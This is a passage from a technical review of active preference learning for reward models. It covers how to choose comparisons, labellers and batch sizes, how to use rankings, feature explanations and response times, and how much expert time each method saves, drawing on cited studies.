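*Asking Easy Questions* conflicts with Zhao and Jun's rule less than it seems to, because both favour pairs whose average predicted difference is close to zero. They disagree when every plausible reward function rates the two options as nearly equal. Information gain is then almost zero, but Zhao and Jun's rule may keep selecting the pair until the winner is identified. If an expert would choose one memo over another 52% of the time, establishing that preference from this pair alone takes roughly 2,400 answers. For most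 projects that would be a very poor use of a lawyer's time, since picking the slightly worse memo does little harm.

Both arguments also rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, under which a question is hard only when the options have similar rewards. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) points out that people also give unreliable answers when the options are entirely dissimilar. A lawyer may struggle to say whether a good tax memo is better than a good memo on employment law, whatever their rewards. The paper's model of the expert allows for both kinds of ambiguity. Its method also generates new questions instead of scoring every pair in a pool, which saves computation.

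### Starting from a better guess

The first few questions depend heavily on the program's initial estimate of the person's preferences. If an earlier demonstration skewed that estimate, active learning may need several answers to correct it, as happened with the poor robot arm demonstrations in the DemPref experiments.

*Asking Smarter Questions* reduces this waste by separating features that the person demonstrated carefully from those the person neglected. Suppose someone is teaching a robot to carry coffee. They keep the cup well away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it passes to people. The program keeps what it learned about the laptop, but discards its estimate of how much distance from people matters and treats all values as equally plausible. A language model identifies features that probably don't matter, such as the distance to an apple, and the program sets their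 weights close to zero. Information gain then favours pairs of paths that differ in their distance from people, because the remaining uncertainty is about that feature.

The program can also show the person which feature to focus on while answering. In simulation, the better starting point beat the usual one by up to 30.8% when there were few questions. In the user study, the starting point and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and combining them worked better still. An obvious weakness is that if the program wrongly classes a feature as irrelevant or well understood, it will rarely select questions about it again.

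Another way to ask fewer questions is to learn only what a decision requires. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) deals with medical treatments that affect several outcomes, where clinicians have to say which combination of outcomes is better. Its program scores each question by how much the answer would reveal about the treatment's effect, not about the clinicians' preferences in general. If a treatment never changes how long patients stay in hospital, for example, there is little reason to ask how much the length of stay matters. The questions use combinations of outcomes that occurred in actual patients, so clinicians don't have to judge implausible cases.

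### Large networks

Most of these methods assume a handful of weights. A neural network has thousands or billions, and keeping a full probability distribution over them is impractical. Researchers usually train several networks instead and treat them as a sample from that distribution, but five networks is a small sample, and training even that many after every answer is slow.

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, proposed a faster method called PreferenceEKF. It relies on earlier findings that a network can learn many tasks by changing its parameters in a relatively small number of directions:

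1. The program trains a network on a small set of comparisons and records how its parameters change.
2. It finds the 200 directions that account for most of the movement.
3. It keeps a bell-shaped probability distribution over positions along those directions.
4. After each answer, an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking moving objects from noisy measurements, shifts the centre of the distribution and adjusts its spread.
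5. The program draws 100 networks from the distribution and uses them to calculate the information gain of each candidate pair.

The networks in the main experiments had more than 4,000 parameters. A table of how the uncertainties of 4,000 parameters relate to each other has 16 million entries, while a table for 200 directions has only 40,000. The filter also learns from each new answer without reprocessing the old ones. As a result, PreferenceEKF ran about five times as fast as training five separate networks. This could reduce the expert's waiting time as well as the computing bill. Participants in the DemPref study waited about 45 seconds for each question.

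Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 simulated tasks involving walking robots, a robotic hand and mazes. A program answered 60 comparisons per task, with some random mistakes. PreferenceEKF predicted new answers at least as well as four other ways of tracking uncertainty. Of the scoring rules they tried, only information gain made active learning match or beat random selection for all five methods.

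Sixty answers contain at most 60 bits, but specifying 200 numbers to one part in 16 each would take 800 bits. The network can still make useful predictions because many settings of those numbers rank the attempts in much the same way.

However, better predictions did not lead to clearly better behaviour. Policies trained on the reward models from all the active methods performed about equally well, and about the same as or slightly worse than policies trained on the true reward. The main results also involve no human answers. None of the methods accurately predicted labels collected from many online workers. The researchers attribute this to the single bell-shaped distribution, which suits one person's preferences but can't represent a group that disagrees.

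### Choosing whom to ask

A project with several labellers has to choose who answers each question as well as which questions to ask. Researchers usually describe a labeller's reliability with a number β that multiplies the difference in reward between the two options in the Bradley-Terry formula. When β is 0, the labeller answers at random, and when β is large, the labeller almost always picks the better option.

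Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) found in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* that always asking the most reliable person can be a mistake. Suppose A is known to be better than B, but the difference in reward could be either 1 or 3. A perfect labeller would choose A in either case, so the answer would provide no information. A labeller with β = 1 would choose A 73% of the time if the difference is 1 and 95% of the time if it is 3. How often that labeller errs therefore indicates how close the options are, although each answer provides only about 0.07 bits.

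In a simulation by Barnett and colleagues with three weights, 21 labellers and 100 random questions about restaurants, picking the most informative labeller each time beat always picking the most reliable one. The program picked very reliable labellers first, to establish which options were better, and less reliable ones later, to estimate by how much. The researchers also warn against choosing labellers by volume removal, because it favours reliable labellers even when their answers would not make the program's estimates more accurate.

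A labeller's reliability can also vary with the subject. *The Expertise Problem* (2022) describes the task as choosing the person and the question together. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, do this with D-optimal design. They give each labeller a separate reliability parameter β for each category of question, such as law or mathematics, then select the labeller and pair of answers that most increase the determinant of the information matrix. They prove that, with enough comparisons, no other way of choosing questions and labellers would estimate the reward more precisely by the D-optimal measure.

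In this model, the information gained from one answer about a given pair is proportional to β² × p(1 − p), where β is the labeller's consistency and p is their chance of choosing the better option. The table compares a contractor with an expert who is twice as consistent.

| Difference in reward | Contractor (β = 1) | Expert (β = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, a close call | 0.24 | 0.79 |
| 2, a clear difference | 0.10 | 0.07 |

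The expert's answer is worth more than three contractors' answers on the close call, but less than one contractor's answer on the clear difference. If expert time is the limit, the expert should handle the close calls. If money is the limit and the expert costs five times as much as a contractor, the contractor is better value on both kinds of comparison.

*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that considers the cost of asking when it decides, at each step, whether to ask someone or act on what it has already learned. In the main test, the program recommended conferences to a student and could consult three simulated professors about which kinds of paper were relevant. A version that chose which professor to consult did much better than one that consulted a professor at random, which usually failed to identify the best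 conference.

The test was easy for the method, though. One professor answered at random, and another had only about a 52% chance of answering even the clearest question correctly. Freedman and colleagues compared the method with simpler ones that could consult only the second professor. The results therefore show the value of avoiding useless labellers more than that of choosing carefully among competent ones.

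All these methods assume that the labellers want the same thing and differ only in how often they make mistakes. They don't correct for consistent biases, such as a preference for confident but wrong medical advice. The methods also need an estimate of each person's β. A hospital with one physician and several contractors could estimate it by having the contractors answer questions the physician has already answered, though answering those questions takes some of the physician's time.

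## Asking questions in batches

Choosing each question based on all earlier answers gets the most out of each answer, but the expert has to wait while the next question is computed. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) measured 79 to 189 seconds of computing per question in five simulated tasks. The alternative is to choose a batch of questions and update the reward only after collecting all the answers.

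Retraining can cause even longer waits. Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, give the example of a medical specialist who labels one MRI scan and then has to wait for the model to retrain before labeling the next. A lawyer who needs 13 hours to compare 76 pairs of memos would spend another 75 hours waiting if the model took an hour to retrain between answers. With batches of ten, the lawyer would have to wait only seven times.

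Batches also let experts work in parallel. If every question depends on the previous answer, only one person can work at a time, but four lawyers can split a batch of 12 and answer three questions each.

### What a batch loses

The drawback is that earlier answers in a batch can't guide the choice of later questions. Suppose the robot has to learn how fast to reach for a plate, and the right speed lies in one of 16 equally likely bands. Each comparison shows whether the right speed is above or below some point, and the person never makes a mistake. If the robot asks one question at a time, each answer halves the remaining range, so four questions are enough. A batch of three can only cut the range to a quarter, so the robot needs two batches, or six questions. To find the band in a single batch, it has to ask about all 15 boundaries.

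The table assumes 45 seconds of computing before each batch.

| Questions per batch | Total questions | Total time at 10 s per answer | Total time at 10 min per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 min 40 s | 43 min |
| 3 | 6 | 2 min 30 s | 62 min |
| 15 | 15 | 3 min 15 s | 151 min |

With quick answers, batches of three save time. With slow ones, they cost the expert almost 20 minutes.

The loss is smaller when there are several unrelated things to learn. If the robot also had to learn how high to lift the plate and how far to stay from the edge of the table, a batch with one question each about speed, height and distance would lose nothing, because the answer about speed would not change what to ask about height.

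### Near copies

Picking the questions with the highest individual scores makes the loss worse. If a choice between speeds of 4 and 6 metres per second has the highest information gain, a choice between 4.1 and 6.1 will score almost as high, so the batch fills up with near copies of the same question.

When 10% of answers are wrong, a question that splits the possibilities in half gives 0.53 bits. If the expert answers two more copies of it, the second answer adds 0.21 bits and the third 0.12. The total is 0.86 bits, compared with 1.59 for three independent questions. (A majority vote gives slightly less than 0.86, because it ignores whether all three answers agreed.) Any number of copies can give at most one bit, while ten independent questions would give 5.3. Copies give even less if the expert makes the same mistake on every one.

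Kirsch and colleagues tripled the size of a standard collection of handwritten digits by adding slightly altered copies of each image, then requested labels in batches of ten. Choosing the ten highest-scoring images worked worse than choosing at random.

### Scoring the whole batch

Their remedy, BatchBALD, applies the information-gain formula to all the answers at once:

gain = H(all answers together) − sum of average H(each answer once the weights are known)

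For the three copies, the first term is 2.27 bits and the second is 3 × 0.47 = 1.41 bits, so the correct score is their difference, 0.86 bits. Adding three separate scores would give 1.59 bits.

Scoring every possible batch is impractical, since 200 questions can form about 22 quadrillion batches of ten. BatchBALD builds the batch one question at a time, always choosing the question that adds the most information to those already chosen. Kirsch and colleagues proved that a batch built this way has at least 63% of the information in the best possible batch.

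On the original digits, BatchBALD needed a median of 90 labelled images to reach 90% accuracy, compared with 120 when picking the highest-scoring images. It did almost as well as choosing one image at a time. On a harder dataset that included letters, picking the highest-scoring images was no better than random selection, even with batches of five, while BatchBALD beat both. The labels came with the datasets, so these experiments measured how many labels each method needed but not how long people would take to provide them.

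Ober, Diethe and colleagues (2025) showed in *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* that BatchBALD can still choose the same question twice when answers are unreliable, which they consider a flaw. A repeat can be useful, though, because the second copy in the example adds 0.21 bits, more than a new question adds if its answer is nearly certain. Their method looks for questions whose predicted probabilities are uncertain and vary independently of each other. On a collection of photographs, it was more accurate than BatchBALD and, with batches of 10 and 50, much faster.

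### Choosing varied questions from a shortlist

Robotics researchers have tested simpler methods that score each question separately and then remove near copies. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) start with 500,000 random pairs of robot movements, keep the 200 with the highest information gain and select ten of those. They describe each question by the differences between its two movements' features, such as speed, and treat two questions as similar if these differences are close.

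**Clustering** sorts the 200 questions into ten groups of similar ones and takes the most central question from each. This has to be an actual question because a group's average may not match any pair of movements. A variant first discards every question inside the outline of the whole set, so that the chosen ones are further apart.

**Successive elimination** finds the two most similar questions on the shortlist, deletes the one with the lower information gain, and repeats until ten remain. Suppose the program must instead choose two questions from a shortlist of four. Question A has an information gain of 0.50 bits and shows two movements that differ only in speed, by 2.0 units. Question B has a gain of 0.49 bits, and its movements also differ only in speed, by 2.1 units. Questions C and D have gains of 0.30 and 0.28 bits, and their movements differ only in distance from people, by 2.0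 units in C and 2.3 in D. A and B are the most similar, so the program deletes B. C and D are the next most similar, so it deletes D. This leaves A and C, whereas choosing by information gain alone would have given A and B.

**Determinantal point processes**, or DPPs, are probability distributions that favour varied sets. The program fills in a table with one row and one column per question, using the questions' scores and their similarities. The probability of choosing a set is proportional to the determinant of its part of the table. For two questions, in the simplest version, the determinant is

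(first score × second score)² × (1 − similarity²)

where similarity is 1 for identical questions and close to 0 for very different ones. If A and B have a similarity of 0.995, their determinant is about 0.0006. If A and C have a similarity of 0.02, theirs is 0.0225, or almost 40 times as large, even though C has a much lower score than B. An exact copy always gives zero.

Finding the most probable set of ten is also impractical, so the program again adds one question at a time, choosing whichever gives the largest determinant. Developers have to decide how close two questions must be to count as similar, and how much weight to give information relative to variety. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) tuned these settings on 100 simulated reward functions and tested them on 100 others. He recommends DPPs when experts work in parallel and computing time matters less,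 and successive elimination when questions have to be ready quickly.

All these methods depend on a sensible measure of similarity between questions. Swapping the two movements in a question reverses the sign of every difference, so the distance formula places the two versions far apart even though they are equivalent. Developers should check for swapped versions before building a batch.

In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) score whole batches for language models by D-optimal design, which also uses a determinant. To save computing, they estimate each pair's contribution when every candidate is included, then choose the pairs with the largest estimates. Identical pairs get the same estimate, so this shortcut can bring duplicates back into the batch. In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) give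 a bonus to prompts unlike those already chosen. Each time the program adds a comparison to the batch, it lowers the bonus for similar prompts, which takes very little computing.

### Fewer questions or less waiting

Biyik and colleagues compared the shortlist methods on five simulated tasks, with 100 random reward functions per task and simulated users who never made mistakes. Each method selected six batches of ten questions, or nine batches in a moon landing task with more features. DPPs learned the weights best in every task except the moon landing, where successive elimination did best. Successive elimination came second overall, followed by a time-limited direct search for the best batch, the two clustering methods and, last, choosing by score alone.

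The batch methods took about three seconds of computing time per question, while designing questions one at a time took 36 seconds in a driving task and 146 in a swimming task. The 2018 experiments had shown a similar gap, which the Stanford AI Lab described as a speed-up of 15 to 50 times.

Batching accounts for only part of that speed-up. The one-at-a-time method designed new movements for every question, while the batch methods chose from movements prepared in advance. Biyik and colleagues acknowledge that this difference could bias the comparison, but argue that choosing one question at a time from the same pool would still be slow, because the program would have to score the pool after every answer.

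The use of prepared movements also makes it harder to compare how many questions each method needs. In a simple artificial problem from 2018, asking one question at a time took fewer questions than any batch method, as theory predicts. It did worse than batches in the moon landing task and an object-tossing task, but that was because its search for new movements often settled on poor questions, so these results don't show that ignoring recent answers helps.

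When Biyik and colleagues compared methods over the first four minutes of computing, the DPP method clearly outperformed both random selection and asking one question at a time. In the driving task, four minutes is enough to prepare about 70 questions in batches but only six one at a time. The comparison leaves out the time people need to answer. If each answer takes five seconds, batches save time unless they need about five times as many questions as asking one at a time. If each answer takes ten minutes, batches stop saving time once they need just over 5% more questions.

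The theoretical limit on how many extra questions a batch method needs is too loose for planning. With batches of ten, successive elimination is guaranteed to remove at least 95% as much volume as the best one-at-a-time strategy after about 30 times as many questions. The proof counts only the best of the ten questions in each batch. The same guarantee covers choosing questions by score alone, the worst method in the experiments, so it doesn't help in choosing between batch methods.

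The researchers also asked ten people to answer 150 questions each in the driving and tossing tasks, in batches of ten chosen by successive elimination. They judged that about 70 answers were enough for sensible driving and about 100 for tossing. The system picked up individual differences, including one person who would rather hit another car than leave the road. But nobody answered random questions or questions chosen one at a time for comparison, so the study shows that batches can work with real people but doesn't show how much time they save.

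### How large a batch should be

When a single expert takes minutes over each judgment, the best batch size may be one. While a lawyer spends ten minutes comparing two memos, for example, the program can work out two follow-up questions, one for each possible answer. If that takes less than ten minutes, the lawyer never waits, and each question is still chosen using all the earlier answers. This stops working when retraining takes hours or several experts work at once.

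With several experts, the batch needs at least one question per expert. If an expert is available only for fixed sessions, the natural batch is the number of questions they can answer in one session, with retraining between sessions. Larger batches are safer when there are many unrelated features to learn, because the questions can cover different features.

The selection method also affects how large a batch can be. In the digit experiments, BatchBALD did about as well with batches of ten as with batches of five, and only slightly worse with 40. Picking the highest-scoring images gave much worse results as batches grew. Shen and colleagues tested batches of 125 to 1,000 comparisons for language models and got better results from smaller batches with frequent retraining, which took only minutes.

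*Diversity-Aware Batch-Mode Active Learning for Efficient Sampling in Data-Driven Constitutive Modeling* (2026), a study of computer models of materials, used batches of at most four because larger ones make it harder to find questions that are both uncertain and varied. Retraining its model took much more effort than answering queries, which favours batching. A project with expensive experts and a small reward model is in the opposite position, so it has less reason to use large batches.

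Both the 2018 and 2024 papers suggest starting with small batches and increasing their size, because the first answers are the most informative. For example, batches of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 30 would cover 60 questions with one fewer wait than six batches of ten, and the program would update after the second answer instead of the tenth. Neither paper tested this. Starting small may not always help, since in the plate example a batch of three gives two bits instead of three whether it comes early or late.

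If the policy is still learning, some of the questions also have to be saved for behaviour it hasn't produced yet. Asking all the questions at the start led to the endless rallies in Pong. A physician with time for 180 comparisons could answer batches of 10, 20 and 30 before the policy starts training, then batches of 40 at a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through training. Each later batch should include the policy's newest attempts.

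## Rankings, selections and explanations instead of yes-or-no answers

Each answer to a two-way comparison carries at most one bit, however well a program chooses the comparison. An answer chosen from more possibilities can carry more. Four drafts can go in 24 different orders, so an expert who ranks them provides up to log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits. The ranking also gives the results of all six pairwise comparisons, but it carries fewer than six bits because some results follow from others. For example, if A beats B and B beats C, the ranking must also place A above C.

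How much time ranking saves depends on how long the expert spends reading compared with sorting. Suppose a lawyer needs five minutes to read a memo and almost no time to choose between two. A comparison then takes ten minutes and yields at most 0.1 bits per minute. Ranking four memos takes 20 minutes of reading and perhaps five of sorting, which raises the limit to 0.18 bits per minute because each memo is compared with three others instead of one. With single words, sorting takes most of the time, so ranking saves much less.

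### How a program learns from a ranking

Martín-Urcelay and colleagues measured both the number of questions and the time taken in seconds in a word-sorting experiment. The program must learn which words people consider positive. It represents each word as a list of 300 numbers, taken from an existing language tool, and looks for weights that turn the list into a score. Words with scores above a cut-off count as positive. People's ratings of words rise roughly in a straight line with such scores, so an answer about which word is *more* positive also helps locate the cut-off.

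When someone picks the most positive word from a set, the model assumes that

P(picks word i) = exp(k × score of i) / sum of exp(k × score) over all words in the set

where a larger k means a more consistent person. With two words, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. A ranking is a series of such picks. The person takes the best word, then the best of those left, and so on, and the program multiplies the probabilities. Statisticians call this the Plackett-Luce model.

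Suppose k is 1 and three words have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The first word has a e² / (e² + e + 1), or 67%, chance of being ranked first, and the second then has a 73% chance of being ranked above the third. The predicted order therefore has a probability of 0.67 × 0.73, or 49%, while the exact reverse has a probability of about 2%. If someone gives the reverse order, the program shifts a lot of probability away from those scores.

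In the experiment, people who ranked four words also marked where the positive ones ended. Four words can be ranked in 24 ways and the mark can go in five places, so there are 24 × 5 = 120 possible answers, or 6.9 bits. Picking one of four words and labelling it allows eight possible answers, or three bits.

### Fewer questions, but not always less time

Ranking four words cut the number of questions needed for 75% accuracy from 1,310 to 191, but cut the time only from 95 minutes to 55. Picking one of four words took 51 minutes to reach the same accuracy. The number of questions fell by a factor of 6.9 for ranking and 2.8 for picking, close to what would be expected from the limits of 6.9 and 3 bits.

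These figures are for words the program chose for their information gain. With randomly chosen sets of four words, it needed 315 rankings, still far fewer than 1,310 labels. But at 17.3 seconds each, those rankings would take 91 minutes, so ranking random words saves almost no time over labelling well-chosen ones.

For the timings, the only part that used real people, 101 participants each answered 20 picking questions and 20 ranking questions, with sets of two to eight words. After removing those who failed attention checks, the researchers fitted two straight lines, where n is the number of words in the set:

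- picking: 4.01 + 0.63n seconds
- ranking: −0.32 + 4.41n seconds

Each extra word therefore costs about 0.6 seconds when people pick and 4.4 seconds when they rank. Individual answers varied widely around both lines.

Nobody in the study labelled single words. The figure of 4.37 seconds per label appears to be an extrapolation, since it is the average of the 4.64 and 4.09 seconds that the two lines give for a set of one word. If a practised person could label a word in less than about 2.3 seconds, plain labels would be the fastest of the three methods.

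For each word, the simulated labeller drew a score from a bell curve with the same average and spread as people's published ratings, then answered according to those scores. This reproduces disagreement between people, but not tiredness, slips or the difficulty of keeping several items in mind.

The researchers repeated the experiment with landscape photographs, using published ratings of their beauty. Labels alone did not reach 65% accuracy within 2,000 questions, while both picking and ranking reached it in 900 or fewer. Ranking needed 84% fewer questions than labelling to reach 63%. At that rate, ranking four photographs saves time if it takes less than about six times as long as labelling one, but the researchers did not time anyone doing these tasks with photographs.

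### Bits per second

Martín-Urcelay and colleagues propose judging questions by expected information divided by expected time. This rule can be used to choose a question's size as well as its type. The table combines the fitted times with the largest amount of information each answer could carry.

| Question | Most information | Time | Most information per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1 bit | 4.4 s | 0.23 bits |
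| Pick one of 4 and label it | 3 bits | 6.5 s | 0.46 bits |
| Pick one of 10 and label it | 4.3 bits | 10.3 s | 0.42 bits |
| Rank 4 and mark the cut-off | 6.9 bits | 17.3 s | 0.40 bits |
| Rank 10 and mark the cut-off | 25.3 bits | 43.8 s | 0.58 bits |

The rule itself uses expected information, which is lower. Calculating this after every answer would be slow, but the researchers found that the ratio between question types stayed about the same throughout learning, so the program can estimate the ratio once from a few early questions.

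By this rule, the best picking question offers three words. Picking from ten teaches the program more per question but less per second. For rankings, the amount learned per second kept rising up to ten words, the largest set the researchers considered. Choosing questions this way cut learning time by more than 57% compared with well-chosen labels. However, no participant ranked more than eight words, so the time for ten is an extrapolation, which assumes that people don't slow down or become careless as the list grows. When the researchers tried a different set of answering times, the best question was a pick between two words.

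Ranking larger sets also helps less when the expert can't reliably tell neighbouring items apart, because much of the order is guesswork. Measuring an expert's answering times and consistency therefore requires a trial with that expert and the actual material. An hour is enough to time a few questions of each type.

### Asking which features matter

A comparison shows which option someone prefers but not why. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested two follow-up questions, using pictures of mushrooms that differed in six features, including colour, smell and weight. After choosing a mushroom, people could say which one they preferred on each feature. They could also describe in their own words which features had mattered.

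The features people leave out of their descriptions are also useful. If someone mentions only colour and smell, the program treats the other four features as irrelevant to that choice. It can then swap those features between the two mushrooms and keep the same winner. If the mushrooms differ in all four, there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 ways to swap one or more of them, so one answer becomes 16 training examples, including the original.

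People may forget to mention something that matters. Eight of the 15 new examples swap the weights, so if weight did matter and the person didn't mention it, some of those eight may have the wrong winner. Swapping is also difficult with text, since there is no simple way to exchange the tone of two memos without changing anything else. For language models, written feedback and scoring criteria serve a similar purpose.

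In simulations, the method that combined both follow-ups with ordinary comparisons needed the fewest examples to learn the reward. Its advantage was largest when only one of the six features mattered. It also beat comparisons alone in a flight-booking task where people wrote the descriptions and a language model identified the features they mentioned.

Peng and colleagues then recruited 36 people and split them into three equal groups. The first group only compared mushrooms, the second also compared every feature, and the third did both and described what mattered. Each person answered 30 questions. Reward models again did best when trained on the third group's answers.

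People who compared every feature took longer than those who only compared mushrooms, were more frustrated and found it harder to describe their preferences. The group that also wrote descriptions showed no significant increase on any of these measures, although it apparently had the most to do. Peng and colleagues conclude that describing what matters feels more natural than going through a full list. That is plausible, but 12 people per group is too few to rule out a substantial increase in workload.

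The participants also knew exactly which features counted, because the researchers had given them a scoring rule. A physician comparing two treatment plans has no such rule and may leave out something important because it seems too obvious to mention.

### Telling the expert what to look at

A program can also explain its question to the expert. The one in *Asking Smarter Questions* names the feature that the person neglected while demonstrating. The gain of up to 30.8% from that program's better starting point came from the most favourable case, after four questions. A better guide for planning is the average improvement over ordinary active learning across all 20 simulated cases, which was 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten.

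Twelve people then taught a simulated robot to carry a coffee mug. Each tried four versions of the system, with and without the better starting point and with and without explanations. They answered ten questions on each of two tasks per version. Explanations made the questions easier to answer and their purpose clearer, and reduced the reported workload. The better starting point did not change the workload.

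But participants did not feel significantly more able to express what the robot needed to learn, and they had no clear favourite among the four versions. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features without guidance.

The simulations suggest this discomfort points to a real problem. When the person had neglected only one feature, explanations helped at first, but the learned reward got worse after more questions. Someone who thinks only about the mug's distance from people gives no information about how to weigh that against its distance from a laptop. Explanations are therefore probably most useful for the first few questions, after which the expert should go back to judging the whole movement. The researchers also told the program which feature people had neglected in each task. A program that has to work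 this out will sometimes direct people to the wrong feature.

Comparisons were much less physically demanding than guiding a robot's arm. The overall workload scores were 17.4 for comparisons and 24.2 for guiding the arm, but with 12 people in each group, this difference could be due to chance. Without the physical scale, the scores were 20.1 and 22.7, so there is no good evidence that comparisons take less mental effort.

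### Building a ranking from a tournament

An expert who can't rank a long list at once can still produce a ranking by comparing two items at a time, as chess tournaments rank players from individual games. Putting 100 items in exact order takes log₂(100!) bits of information, so even an expert who never made mistakes would need about 525 comparisons on average. Comparing every pair would take 4,950.

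Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, tested several ways of choosing the pairs. In a Swiss tournament, each round matches items with similar scores so far, and the results update the scores before the next round. Their own version, Swiss InfoGain, instead ranks possible pairs by

p × (1 − p)

where p is the predicted chance that the first item wins. Two items with equal ratings score 0.25. On the chess scale, where a gap of 400 points gives the stronger item about a 90% chance, such a pair scores only 0.09.

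In simulations with 100 items, the Swiss InfoGain tournament needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. Randomly chosen pairs, scored with the Bradley-Terry model, needed more than 17,500 to give more accurate ratings than the tournament. The tournament therefore used about 86% fewer comparisons and, at four seconds per comparison, would take less than three hours instead of more than 19.

The saving looks so large partly because random selection wastes many comparisons on repeats. There are only 4,950 pairs among 100 items, so 17,500 random comparisons cover each pair three or four times on average. The simulation also included no people. For long documents, 2,500 comparisons would still be far too many, taking about 417 hours at ten minutes each.

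The pairing rule is half the volume-removal score, so it has the same weakness of favouring items that are too similar to tell apart. The tournament rates only the items in it. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos suggest training a reward model on the results to score new items, but they did not test this. A tournament is therefore most useful when the expert has a fixed list to sort, such as 20 candidate policies or a set of test answers, and can wait between rounds.

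### How long the expert hesitates

People usually take longer to choose when their preference is weak, so response time can show how strong a preference is. Recording it requires no extra work from the expert. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) points out that response times can be recovered from ordinary time stamps, even in experiments designed for something else.

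Li, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, used the drift-diffusion model, a standard model from psychology. It treats a decision as a running total of evidence that moves up and down at random while drifting towards the better option at a rate equal to the difference in reward, u. The person chooses one option when the total reaches a, or the other when it reaches −a. Cautious people have a larger a, so they decide more slowly and more consistently. If the program ignores response times, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

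The table shows the model's predictions for a = 1.

| Difference in reward | Chance of choosing the better option | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 s |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 s |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 s |

Choices alone can hardly separate the last two rows, because the person picks the better option almost every time in both. The decision times differ by almost a third. The model also gives a simple formula:

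u / a = average choice / average decision time

where a choice counts as 1 for the first option and −1 for the second. If someone picks the first option ten times out of ten in a total of five seconds, the estimate is 10/5 = 2. If the same ten choices take 3.3 seconds, the estimate is 3. The program calculates this ratio for each question and then fits the weights of the features to the results.

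Li and colleagues tested the method on three datasets of real choices and response times. They fitted the model to each participant, then simulated that participant's answers to new questions under a fixed limit on total time. The program consistently made fewer errors in identifying a participant's favourite option when it used response times. The improvement came mainly from questions where preferences were strong, while response times added little but did not increase errors where preferences were weak.

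They also tried concentrating on close calls, which carry the most information per choice. This did worse than spreading the questions evenly. The program can't tell in advance which calls are close, and close calls take more of the limited time. In the table's model, a pair with no difference takes one second on average, twice as long as a pair with a difference of 2. A rule that measures an expert's effort by the number of questions will therefore overrate close calls when the expert is paid by the hour.

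Later papers apply the same model to harder problems. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses it to train reward functions, and *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses it for labellers who want different things. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that yes-or-no answers alone are not always enough for a system to adapt to each new person from a few examples, and that adding response times solves this problem. These results depend on people hesitating as the model predicts.

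Response times in real labelling projects may not be so clean. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) makes a much weaker assumption. It only ranks comparisons from fastest to slowest within a group, such as one person's answers, and trains the reward model to predict larger differences for the faster ones. With simulated response times, it needed 61% to 83% of the data to match ordinary training.

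They then tried it on 227 crowdworkers' comparisons of language-model answers, but the response times did not help. One likely reason is that the workers also had to rate the strength of their preference and justify it, so the recorded times included much more than the decision. Asking people whether their preference was slight or clear gave a small improvement that could have been due to chance. Agreement between the four people who judged each pair did help. On an outside test, a reward model trained with that signal matched one trained the ordinary way, using about 30% fewer pairs. But this saves expert time only if the project already collects several judgments per pair.

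Another reason for caution is that Martín-Urcelay and colleagues found no difference in answering time between questions from early, middle and late stages of learning, once they allowed for the number of words. They had expected later questions to be harder. With long documents, a few seconds of hesitation will also be hard to detect within ten minutes of reading. Response times are therefore most promising for short clips or images, with one plain question at a time and no distractions.

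### When a question asks too much

The attention checks in the word study give some idea of how much harder ranking is than picking. Each type of question had five checks, using pairs of words with an obvious answer, such as "happy" and "sad". Of the 101 participants, 18 failed at least one check on the picking questions and 38 on the ranking questions. Some may have misunderstood how to place the cut-off, but the lists had only two words, and the simulated labeller that produced the savings never made this kind of mistake.

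People also have trouble when a question involves too many features. In *High-dimensional Regret Minimization*, Liao, Lall and colleagues (2025) asked 30 people which attributes they considered when choosing among cars, houses and basketball players. The lists contained 57, 33 and 104 attributes, but more than 80% of participants considered five or fewer. A question that displays 20 attributes therefore gives most people a lot to read that won't affect their answer.

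Their system shows two options described by at most seven attributes and tells people to assume everything else is equal. People can also answer that none of the attributes shown matters to them, which lets the program discard all of them at once. Fifteen questions are enough to cover 100 attributes. In simulations, the system found the user's favourite option after about 34 questions, while an earlier method needed roughly 1,100. However, the simulated users never contradicted themselves, and one careless "none of these matters" could remove an attribute that the person cares about.

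The same 30 people tried this system and an alternative on the car data. The alternative first asked them to select between two and seven important attributes from the full list. It generally needed fewer questions after that, but its questions were harder. People rated the short comparisons higher, at 7.10 on average against 6.37. Eighteen preferred the cars they found through the short comparisons, and eight preferred those from the alternative.

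For the lawyer with the memos, ranking four in 25 minutes is a better use of time than comparing pairs at ten minutes each if the ranking carries more than 2.5 times as much information as one comparison. In theory it can carry 4.6 times as much, so ranking can still be better even if the lawyer makes some mistakes. To check this, the lawyer can rank a set of four, then compare a few pairs from the same set a day or two later. If the comparisons contradict the ranking much more often than repeated comparisons contradict each other, the lawyer should rank three memos at a time or go back to pairs.

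## Whether selected questions beat random ones for language models

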